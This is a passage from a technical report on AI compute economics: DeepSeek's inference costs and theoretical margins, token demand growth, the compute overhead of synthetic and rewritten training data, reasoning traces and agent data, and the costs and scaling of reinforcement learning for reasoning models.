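2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.66 × 10¹¹ + 1.68 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

Without the stored caches, the day's service would have taken 5.7 × 10²² operations. Dividing each stage's tokens by its speed per server gives the number of servers it needed. A prefill server took in 73,700 tokens a second, including those from stored caches, so 608 billion tokens would keep 95 servers busy for a day. The output would keep another 131 busy. The total, 226, almost exactly matches the reported average of 226.75.

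| | Prefill | Decoding | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 266 billion | 168 billion | 434 billion |
| FLOP by the 2N rule | 2.0 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²² |
| Average servers | 95 | 131 | 227 |
| Chip-hours | 18,300 | 25,200 | 43,500 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 30% | 14% | 21% |

V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 102 days of this service. The service used as many chip-hours as pretraining (2.66 million) in 61 days and as many as the whole training run (2.79 million) in 64. It matched training sooner in chip-hours than in FLOP because, by this count, its chips did about 60% as much work per hour as the training chips, which ran at 35% of their peak. Prefill came close to 35%, but decoding was far below it and took 58% of the chip time for 39% of the FLOP.

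Some of the gap arises because the 2N rule leaves out attention. By Erdil's formula, attention in V3 takes about 8.0 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per output token at 4,989 tokens of context, slightly more than the 7.4 × 10¹⁰ given by the 2N rule. Including it doubles the decoding chips' rate to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the training count includes attention as well, pretraining equals about 81 days of service instead of 102, and counting attention in prefill lowers that number somewhat further. So DeepSeek's decoding chips were busier than 14% suggests, though part of the extra arithmetic is needed to keep the cache smaller.

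Other losses are harder to measure. Epoch AI fitted a simple model of inference to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model whose architecture resembles V3's. The fit implied that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure also accounts for communication between chips. Uneven loads slow inference too, because one overloaded chip holds up all the others in its group. DeepSeek limits this by duplicating the busiest experts and balancing requests between chips.

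Demand also rises and falls over the day. DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, and its average excludes those hours. If it had kept all 278 servers for users all day, serving them would have taken 23% more chip-hours.

DeepSeek's speeds are plausible. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server, using open-source software on 12 servers with eight H100s each. The output speed is about 50% higher than DeepSeek's, but the test used 2,000-token inputs, and a steady test load is easier to serve than real traffic.

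### The 545% margin

At $2 per chip-hour, the day's chips cost $87,072. DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned by charging R1's prices for every token.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from stored caches | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

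The difference is 545% of the cost, or 85% of the revenue. DeepSeek says its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stresses that the figure shows only potential profit, and that it counts only the cost of inference, not research, failed experiments, training or staff.

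The calculation is better evidence about costs than about profits. Rent for the chips came to 15% of the theoretical revenue, so DeepSeek could have covered the rent even if most use was free. At the October 2026 H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the rent would have been 21% of that revenue.

### How demand grows

Apart from attention, the number of arithmetic operations a service performs is 2 × active parameters × tokens per request × requests. Doubling any of these three quantities doubles the total. Reasoning models raise the tokens per request because they write out long reasoning before they answer.

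Longer contexts need more compute because there is more input to process and each token requires more arithmetic for attention. The attention arithmetic for a whole request therefore grows roughly with the square of its length. When V3 decodes with 5,000 tokens of context, attention takes about as much arithmetic as applying the parameters. At 50,000 tokens, it takes about 11 times as much as applying the parameters.

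Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which numbered about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could serve if they ran Kimi K2.6, a model with 32 billion active parameters. Epoch AI assumed 1,000 output tokens per request and at least 35 tokens a second for each user.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
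| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest inputs to the longest, mostly because each answer requires processing 14 times as many tokens in total. The rest of the drop comes from the compute per token, which nearly triples. The calculation treats every request as new. Reusing stored caches would greatly reduce the compute needed for a coding agent (a model that works through a task in many steps), which sends much of the same text again at each step. Epoch AI cites evidence that the average request on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, has about 6,000 input tokens, while agentic coding requests average around 25,000.

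Companies rarely publish how much compute their services use, but some disclose how many tokens they process. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's interface for programmers handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. Epoch AI's article from May gives token counts for all of Google's products, for all providers (as estimated by the newsletter Exponential View), and for a month's use by Meta's 85,000 employees.

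| Service | Tokens per second | Compared with DeepSeek's day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | 9 million | 1 |
| Meta employees, one month | 23 million | 2.6 |
| Google's programming interface, October 2026 | 530 million | 59 |
| All Google products, as of May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 134 |
| All providers, estimate as of May 2026 | 5 billion | about 560 |

These totals probably all include input, which costs less to process than output and may come from stored caches. The models also differ in size. If Google ran all 1.2 billion of its tokens a second through a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters, without using stored caches, serving would take 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, more than twice V3's pretraining compute. The true figure could be far lower, because many of those tokens are probably in short search summaries that a small model can write.

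Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens was growing around tenfold a year, both for Google and for all providers. Growth in Google's API has recently been slower, at 40% a quarter, or a little under fourfold a year. Capacity is also growing, by 4.6 times in a year for agentic work, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of findings updated in late 2026.

Token growth does not translate directly into compute growth, because the compute needed for a given task keeps falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as smaller models catch up with larger ones, answers get shorter and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December,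 GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of small models, which tend to be less reliable on other tasks. New use also offsets some of the saving, because people start giving models tasks that were previously too expensive.

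## Synthetic data: the cost of rewriting a training corpus

AI developers also run models to write text for training other models. The arithmetic is the same as in any other inference, but no user is waiting, so the developer can use very large batches. The compute this adds to training depends mostly on the size of the model that writes the text and on how much of its output the developer discards.

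### Why developers generate text

The Chinchilla law implies that a hundredfold increase in training compute requires about ten times as much text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, point out that a developer already using all the good human-written text would then have about a tenth of what it needs. FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, has 15 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cites estimates that public human-written text may run out between 2026 and 2032. Filtering for quality makes the shortage worse. Keeping only the best pages of two large web collections left 0.55 and 1.3 trillion tokens, according to the article.

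Developers can train on the same text several times, but the gains shrink quickly after about four passes. In one of Yu and Xiong's experiments, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 2.2 billion tokens of web text until it stopped improving. By then it had processed 39.3 billion tokens in about 18 passes. It performed only as well as a model trained once on 15.5 billion tokens of fresh text.

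A rewritten page presents the same facts in different words and often in a different format, so a model can learn more from it than from another copy of the original. For example, Yu and Xiong's system turned a sentence about the history of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, into a question and answer about the method's origin. Developers also generate material that has no original on the web.

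| Kind of data | What the model writes | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | An existing page in a new form, such as a tutorial or a table | Size of the rewriter, length of the page |
| New problems | Questions, often modelled on existing ones, with solutions | Writing and checking each problem |
| Filtered reasoning traces | Long worked answers, of which the developer keeps the correct ones | Length of the answer, attempts per correct answer |
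| Agent trajectories | Records of a model working through a task with software tools | Building the tasks and the software setting, running every step |

### The formula for rewriting

Roberts and colleagues combine rewriting and training in one budget:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

N and D describe the new model, as before. R is the fraction of its training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The 4 is made up of 2 for reading the original page and 2 for writing the new version, which they assume is equally long. Dividing the second term by the first gives the overhead:

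generation ÷ training = 2 × N_r × R ÷ (3 × N)

D cancels out, so training the same model for longer leaves the overhead unchanged. The rewriter's relative size makes the largest difference.

| Rewriter | Fraction rewritten | Compute added to training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.71 billion parameters, for a 21.9-billion-parameter model | 32% | 1.7% |
| Same size as the trained model | 100% | 67% |
| Ten times larger than the trained model | 100% | 667% |

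The first row is the largest run in Roberts and colleagues' paper. Rewriting a 14.8-trillion-token corpus, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, with a 1.71-billion-parameter model would take 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of V3's pretraining compute. Using V3 itself as the rewriter would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### How much of the text to rewrite

To find the best fraction, Roberts and colleagues extend the Chinchilla formula:

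L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the familiar penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens. E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, now depends on the fraction rewritten:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

Here λₙ is the part of the test text that natural text covers better, and λₛ is the part that rewrites cover better. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ describe how well the other source covers each part. As R rises, the λₙ term raises the loss because the model sees less natural text, and the λₛ term lowers it. The loss is often lowest at an intermediate R. The paper's central assumption is that rewrites change only this floor, not how fast the loss falls as N and D grow.

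The last term is a penalty for repetition, where T is the number of natural tokens available:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes through the natural text, and the penalty is zero for one pass or fewer. P, s and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. The best R gives the lowest loss for a fixed total compute budget, which includes the compute used to generate the rewrites.

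In the first set of experiments, compute was limited but natural text was plentiful. The natural text came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, had rewritten the pages as maths explanations, lists of frequently asked questions, tables and tutorials. Roberts and colleagues trained models at five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, using eleven mixes that ranged from 0 to 100% rewritten text. They added larger runs on natural text alone, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and used the fit to predict the results of runs at 10²² FLOP.

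The estimated best fraction of rewritten text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²². SmolLM2, which does the rewriting, stays the same size while the trained model grows, so rewriting takes less compute relative to training. At the smallest budget, the best model in the fit has about 290 million parameters, and rewriting all its text would take nearly four times as much compute as training it. At 10²² FLOP, rewriting everything would add only 5% to the training compute. With unlimited compute, the best fraction would be about 33%, so at 10²² FLOP the compute needed for rewriting hardly affects the choice.

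Four training runs of 10²² FLOP each then tested the prediction. Each run trained a model with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens. The table gives loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. General text means Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources.

| Model | General text | Maths | Code | Accuracy on factual and commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
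| 32% rewrites | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% rewrites | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% rewrites | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The predicted fraction of 32% gave the lowest loss on general text, within 1.1% of the forecast. On maths and code, more rewriting always lowered the loss. SmolLM2 had trained on maths and code that FineWeb-Edu largely lacks, so its rewrites probably passed on some of that knowledge. Despite the large falls in loss, accuracy on the questions rose by only 0.3 percentage points at the best fraction.

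When trained on 32% rewrites, the model had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 general text sources, using a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't strictly limit the model trained on its output. But the trained model was 13 times larger than SmolLM2, and the model trained without rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on 6 sources. The comparison also uses the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text less well than the base version. The trained model beat the base version on only 3 of the 16 sources.

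The best fraction of rewritten text also depends on the natural text. With DCLM, a web collection that gave lower losses than FineWeb-Edu before any rewrites were added, the estimated optimum fell to 8%, even without counting the compute used for generation. The gain over natural text alone was 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.08 for FineWeb-Edu. Developers with better natural text therefore have less to gain from this kind of rewriting. In an earlier study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models and also found the best mixtures near 30% rewritten text, but they did not count the compute used to generate the rewrites.

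The 1.7% overhead is low partly because the largest run used only 3.5 training tokens per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20, the same compute would train a model of about 9 billion parameters, and the overhead of rewriting 32% of its training text would be 4%. The overhead would be higher still at ratios above 20.

### When natural text runs out

In the second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of natural text. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, using enough compute for 3 to 24 passes through that text. The rewriter was no larger than the model being trained, and was itself trained on the same 5 billion tokens plus 7 million tokens of sample rewrites by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. This resembles the position of a frontier developer, who has no better model to use.

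Models trained only on natural text got worse after about three passes over it. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best fraction of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, the run with 71% rewrites reached a loss of about 1.165, while the run without rewrites finished at 1.512, or 1.241 if stopped at its best point.

By the overhead formula, generating those rewrites took 47% as much compute as training, or about a third of the total budget. The model trained on about 81 billion tokens, of which 58 billion were rewrites of the same 5 billion tokens. Scarce text therefore raises the demand for compute, because the developer must generate the extra tokens and then train on them.

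A larger rewriter helped only when rewrites made up most of the training text. When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained entirely on rewrites, its loss was 0.069 bits per byte lower with a 3-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 550-million-parameter one. When rewrites made up 13% of the text, the smaller rewriter did slightly better. Roberts and colleagues found arithmetic mistakes and invented details in a sample of rewrites, but did not measure how common they were.

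Yu and Xiong try to prevent such errors by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning. They reward it for text that is well written, stays faithful to the original, and covers what the model being trained on the rewrites has yet to learn. When that model stops improving, they update the rewriter and generate a new set of rewrites. Another model judged 96% of the question-and-answer rewrites faithful to their source, compared with 35% from the same rewriter before this training.

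With this method, the 1.1-billion-parameter model described earlier averaged 55.8% on nine benchmarks, against 51.7% with repetition alone. A model trained on the same number of fresh tokens scored 55.6%. The whole process took 614 H100-hours:

| Stage | H100-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training the rewriter | 29 | 5% |
| Generating text | 89 | 14% |
| Pretraining the model | 496 | 81% |

For the larger model, generating the synthetic data added 24% to pretraining compute and made up for the missing 96% of the natural text. For a 400-million-parameter model, it added 36% and closed only 79% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text. The added percentage is smaller for the larger model because the rewriter has about 1 billion parameters in both cases.

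The rewriter started as a finished model from the Allen Institute for AI, so some of the benefit could have come from the other text that model had learned from. Yu and Xiong therefore also built a rewriter from their own 400-million-parameter model, and most of the benefit remained. Rewriting with this model made the limited text worth 4.8 times as many fresh tokens as repeating it did, compared with 5.2 times for the original rewriter. However, the largest model they tested had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models for which companies run short of text.

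### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a FLOP of decoding the same as a FLOP of training, although a chip does fewer FLOPs per second when decoding. At the rates DeepSeek's chips reached in pretraining, prefill and decoding, rewriting the whole corpus with a model the same size as the one being trained would take about 120% as much chip time as training, rather than the 67% the formula gives. Short pages and large batches should lower that figure, since DeepSeek's service had to handle longer texts and answer users quickly.

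A rewrite may also be shorter than its source. Arcee AI, an American company, trained its model Trinity Large partly on web pages rewritten to fit the same information into fewer tokens, according to VentureBeat. If each rewrite is half as long as the page, the rewriter reads two tokens for each one it writes, so the compute per rewritten token rises from 4N_r to 6N_r, but the model then trains on fewer tokens.

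The formula also leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter. SmolLM2 took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, eleven times as much as Roberts and colleagues' largest run. The omission matters little if the rewriter already exists. In the experiments with limited text, training each rewriter would have added a third to the smallest compute budget and 4% to the largest.

Reuse works in the other direction. If a developer trains k models on the same rewrites, the overhead for each is

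2 × N_r × R ÷ (3 × N × k)

If ten models share the rewrites, the 67% for an equal-sized rewriter drops to under 7%. Roberts and colleagues counted the full compute for rewriting in each run, even though they used the same rewrites in hundreds of runs in their first set of experiments. They had downloaded those rewrites from FinePhrase, a dataset that Hugging Face had already published.

### What real pipelines have used

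FinePhrase has 486 billion tokens in 1.35 billion rewritten documents. SmolLM2 wrote them, using speculative decoding for speed, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HuggingFaceFW/finephrase*. The study behind it, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026), found no further benefit from rewriters larger than about 1 billion parameters. Using a small rewriter therefore saves compute, even when the text will train the largest models. *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, an account of the study, reports that the experiments generated over 1 trillion tokens and took more than 100,000 H100-hours.

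Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset includes 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens, most of them generated by Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. By the 4N_r rule, generating them took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 3% of V3's pretraining compute. That is about 120,000 H100-hours at the 21% utilization of DeepSeek's service. The true figure could be several times higher, because the FinePhrase experiments averaged only around 10 million tokens per H100-hour, while a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter at 21% utilization should produce about 110 million. Some of those experiments, however, used larger rewriters, with up to 27 billion parameters.

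Trinity Large is an example of rewriting at a larger scale. Arcee trained the model, which has 13 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Over 8 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, which The Decoder breaks down into 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text, about 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. DatologyAI generated the data on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. The Hugging Face article puts the total at over a million GPU-hours in about a month, which would cost at least $2.7 million at the October 2026 rental price.

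| Pipeline | Generated tokens | Chip time |
|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase, all experiments | over 1 trillion | over 100,000 H100-hours |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.9 trillion | about 120,000 H100-hours (estimated above) |
| Trinity Large | over 8 trillion | over 1 million H100-hours |
| Olmo 3 | | 4.9 million GPU-hours on older AMD chips |

DataNorth AI's *Arcee AI Releases Trinity-Large-Thinking as Open Source* reports that training took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 1.6 million chip-hours. A B300 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so generating the data took more than a quarter as much chip capacity as training the model. That ratio is far above the 1.7% in Roberts and colleagues' largest run. Trinity has fewer active parameters than their model, a larger share of its text was synthetic, and some of that text was not produced by simple rewriting.

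Companies generate synthetic reasoning data as well as web text. Hugging Face notes that the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of it for its GLM-4.5 models.

The article that recommends spending 80% of compute on data bases its case on a break-even formula. If better data lets a developer reach the same quality with m times less training compute, the developer can spend up to

1 − 1/m

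of the old budget on data without using more compute overall. The article puts m at 6 to 9 for several published projects, including both filtering and rewriting, which gives a limit of 83% to 89%. But this is the point at which the gain disappears, not the best amount to spend. The article's own examples also vary widely. FineWeb-Edu reached the same quality as unfiltered text with 7.9 times fewer tokens, and the project took about 80,000 H100-hours, or 1.6% of a 5-million-hour training run. The developers of SYNTH, a corpus of 75 billion synthetic tokens, spent about 95% of their compute on data, but the article notes that this split has worked only at small scale so far. A developer that already uses a well-filtered corpus should also expect a smaller m, as the DCLM experiment suggests. The evidence therefore supports spending more on data, but not 80% as a general rule.

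### Reasoning traces and failed attempts

Rewriting is cheap because a small model can do it. Writing correct solutions to hard problems takes a strong model, called the teacher, and the developer throws away the attempts that fail. If each attempt has length ℓ and a chance p of being right, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average, so

compute per accepted trace ≈ 2 × N_t × ℓ ÷ p

where N_t is the number of parameters in the teacher. This leaves out the problem itself, which is usually short, and attention. Training a student model with N parameters once on the accepted trace takes 6 × N × ℓ, so

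generation ÷ training = N_t ÷ (3 × p × N)

*When Does Generating More Help* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, used as a teacher, solved 46.6% of the paper's maths problems and 36.5% of its physics problems. This implies 2.1 and 2.7 attempts per correct answer, on average.

Suppose a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, has the same success rate in maths and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each attempt takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and each accepted trace takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, including failed attempts. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on that trace takes 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so generation takes nearly four times as much compute as one training pass. A million accepted traces would require generating 21 billion tokens. At the decoding speed of DeepSeek's service, this would take about 3,200 H800-hours, or $8,800 at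 $2.74 an hour.

Harder problems take much more compute. If the success rate is 5% and each attempt has 50,000 tokens, the teacher model must generate 47 times as many tokens. The arithmetic per token also triples, because attention covers an average of about 25,000 preceding tokens instead of 5,000. Total compute rises about 140-fold. If the chips sustain the same rate of arithmetic, a million traces would take around 460,000 H800-hours, or $1.3 million.

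An average success rate can understate the compute needed to generate correct answers. If a teacher solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, getting one correct answer to every problem takes 5.6 attempts per problem on average, because the hard problems need ten each. The teacher's average success rate of 50% would suggest only two. Developers can save compute by skipping the hard problems, but the student may learn most from those.

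### More answers or more problems

A developer that has used up its problems can always ask the teacher for more answers to them. Guo and colleagues tested how far this goes. For 1,833 maths and 2,010 physics questions, they had teachers keep answering until they had 32 correct answers to each, and trained students on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32. The student's accuracy P followed

P(r) ≈ P∞ − A × r^(−α)

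where r is the number of answers per question and P∞ is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher. Their explanation is that each answer teaches a few steps or skills. The common ones appear in the first few answers, and later answers mostly repeat them.

In maths, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student's score rose from 29.3% when trained on one answer per question to 38.6% when trained on 32. The choice of teacher mattered about as much as the number of answers. With 32 answers per question, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 42.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher and 33.8% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

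For the same number of training examples, adding new questions worked at least as well as adding more answers to the original questions, and clearly better once the number was large. But new questions that the teacher wrote from the old ones did worse than more answers to the originals, again at an equal number of examples. Extra compute can therefore get more out of an existing set of problems, but it is a poor substitute for collecting new ones.

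The whole study used about 2 billion teacher tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote 1.6 billion of them, which would take about 240 H800-hours at the speed of DeepSeek's service. Guo and colleagues then used more than 2,000 GPU-hours for over 500 training runs. Generation took less compute than training because the runs reused the generated text, even though the teacher was several times larger than the students.

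### Data for training agents

To train agents, the developer needs both tasks and environments, the software settings in which a model works, such as a code repository or a simulated shop. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task separately. The table shows how much of the avoidable loss disappears when each number doubles, for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths and coding tasks, where loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate. The last column gives the ratio of synthetic to real data at which the success rate falls 5% below the rate with real data alone.

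| What the developer adds | Cost of one | Avoidable loss removed by doubling | Harmful ratio of synthetic to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | $3.80–4.10 | 25% | 9.4 |
| Task | $0.15–0.21 | 16% | 3.4 |
| Another attempt at the same task | about $0.02 | 7% | 1.4 |

Adding another attempt takes the least compute but helps least, and synthetic attempts start to do harm sooner than other kinds of synthetic data. He et al. suggest that this depends on how well something outside the model can check the data. Code for an environment must run at every step, while a model's own attempts can repeat and strengthen its mistakes.

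The prices are rough, and the paper gives them per task in its entries but per thousand tasks in a caption. Including failures and idle time, an environment cost $2.90 to $11.80, depending on the type of work. New code repositories, apps and websites helped more than new variants of existing ones, but can cost far more. By He and colleagues' estimate, new ones stop being the best purchase above about $40 each.

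How a developer divides the compute budget can matter as much as its size. In a final test with a 14-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues divided the compute according to their fitted formula and reached a success rate of 51.3%. Spending the same compute almost entirely on more attempts gave 42.9%, which their method would have reached with about 60% of the compute.

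## Reasoning models: reinforcement learning and longer answers

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers teach it to do this mainly through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. This increases the need for compute both in training, because the training run has to generate and score a very large number of attempts, and in inference, because the finished model writes longer answers for every user.

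### Learning from checked answers

DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the initial experiment, R1-Zero. The researchers gave the pretrained V3 model problems with known answers and told it to write its reasoning before its final answer. They scored the final answer on whether it was right and in the requested format, and did not grade the reasoning.

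In each training step, the model attempts every question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software compares each score with the average for the same question:

advantage = score − average score for that question

It then changes the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many methods also divide the advantage by the spread of the scores. The updated model then attempts the next set of questions.

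R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew steadily longer, although the score did not reward length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore trained first on a few thousand example answers, then alternated RL with training on further examples. R1 is the same size as V3, so each token takes about the same compute at a given context length. The differences in the table come from both the extra training and the longer answers.

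| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human entrants | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest in contest mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek attributed the weaker results in software engineering to a shortage of such tasks in RL training.

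### What a run costs

For a run with Q questions, G attempts per question and ℓ tokens per attempt, the 2N FLOP per token for generation and the 6N for the update add up to

RL compute ≈ (2N + 6N) × ℓ × G × Q

Q counts a question again each time the run returns to it. The formula leaves out the compute for attention, reading the question and checking the answer. It also leaves out the 2N per token for running a reference copy of the model, if the method uses one. RL compute can grow during a run even if the number of attempts stays the same, because the attempts get longer.

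Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model little feedback for the compute it uses. In DeepSeek's settings for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, and an attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long. If all 512 attempts reached that limit, the step would process 16.8 million tokens and take 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, including the reference copy, but the model would learn from only 512 scores. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would give it 16.8 million predictions to correct. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP in RL as in pretraining.

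R1 was nevertheless cheap beside V3, because the runs were short. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the chip time for each stage:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1-Zero took 512 chips about 198 hours. The total is 5% of the chip time for V3's whole training run and would cost about $400,000 at the October 2026 H100 price. It excludes the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

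*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, measured in chip-hours. The share of FLOP was probably smaller, because chips do less useful work per hour in RL than in pretraining. If utilization was between 5% and 20%, the range Denain and Wu give for RL in their main text, R1-Zero's RL run used between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% to 2.2% of V3's pretraining compute.

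### Where the chip time goes

Slow decoding and uneven attempt lengths account for much of the low utilization. Another cause is that generation and training depend on each other. Developers usually run them on separate groups of chips with different software. The training chips need finished attempts, and the generating chips need the latest parameters, so either group can be idle until the other finishes its work.

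Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of organizing this. In the more common one, the generating chips complete a large batch of attempts, and the training chips then make several updates from it. In the other, called PipelineRL, the generating chips run continuously. They load new parameters as soon as an update is ready, even halfway through an attempt, and continue with the KV cache that the older parameters produced. Some of the training text therefore comes from a slightly outdated model. Results were best when the training chips could run up to eight updates ahead of the generating chips. Both methods reached about the same final accuracy, but PipelineRL used less compute because the chips spent less time idle.

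Some of the work also teaches the model nothing. If all the attempts at a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the parameters. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

When reinforcement learning compares a model's attempts at the same question, it learns nothing if all the attempts are right or all are wrong. With 16 attempts, the chance of this is close to zero if the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, but it is 44% if that chance is 5% or 95%, and 85% if it is 1%. Very hard and very easy questions therefore waste most of the compute spent on them, and useful questions become easy as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed questions that the model had answered correctly in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the accuracy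 that the run could eventually reach. A long run therefore needs a steady supply of harder questions, which is one reason developers pay for new tasks and environments.

Very long attempts also waste compute. Khatri and colleagues cut them off by inserting a sentence that told the model its time was up and it should answer.

### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Pretraining loss falls along a power law. Khatri and colleagues found that a different curve fits RL better. They used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, which would cost over $1 million even at the H100 price, and most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted

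R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the run would reach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

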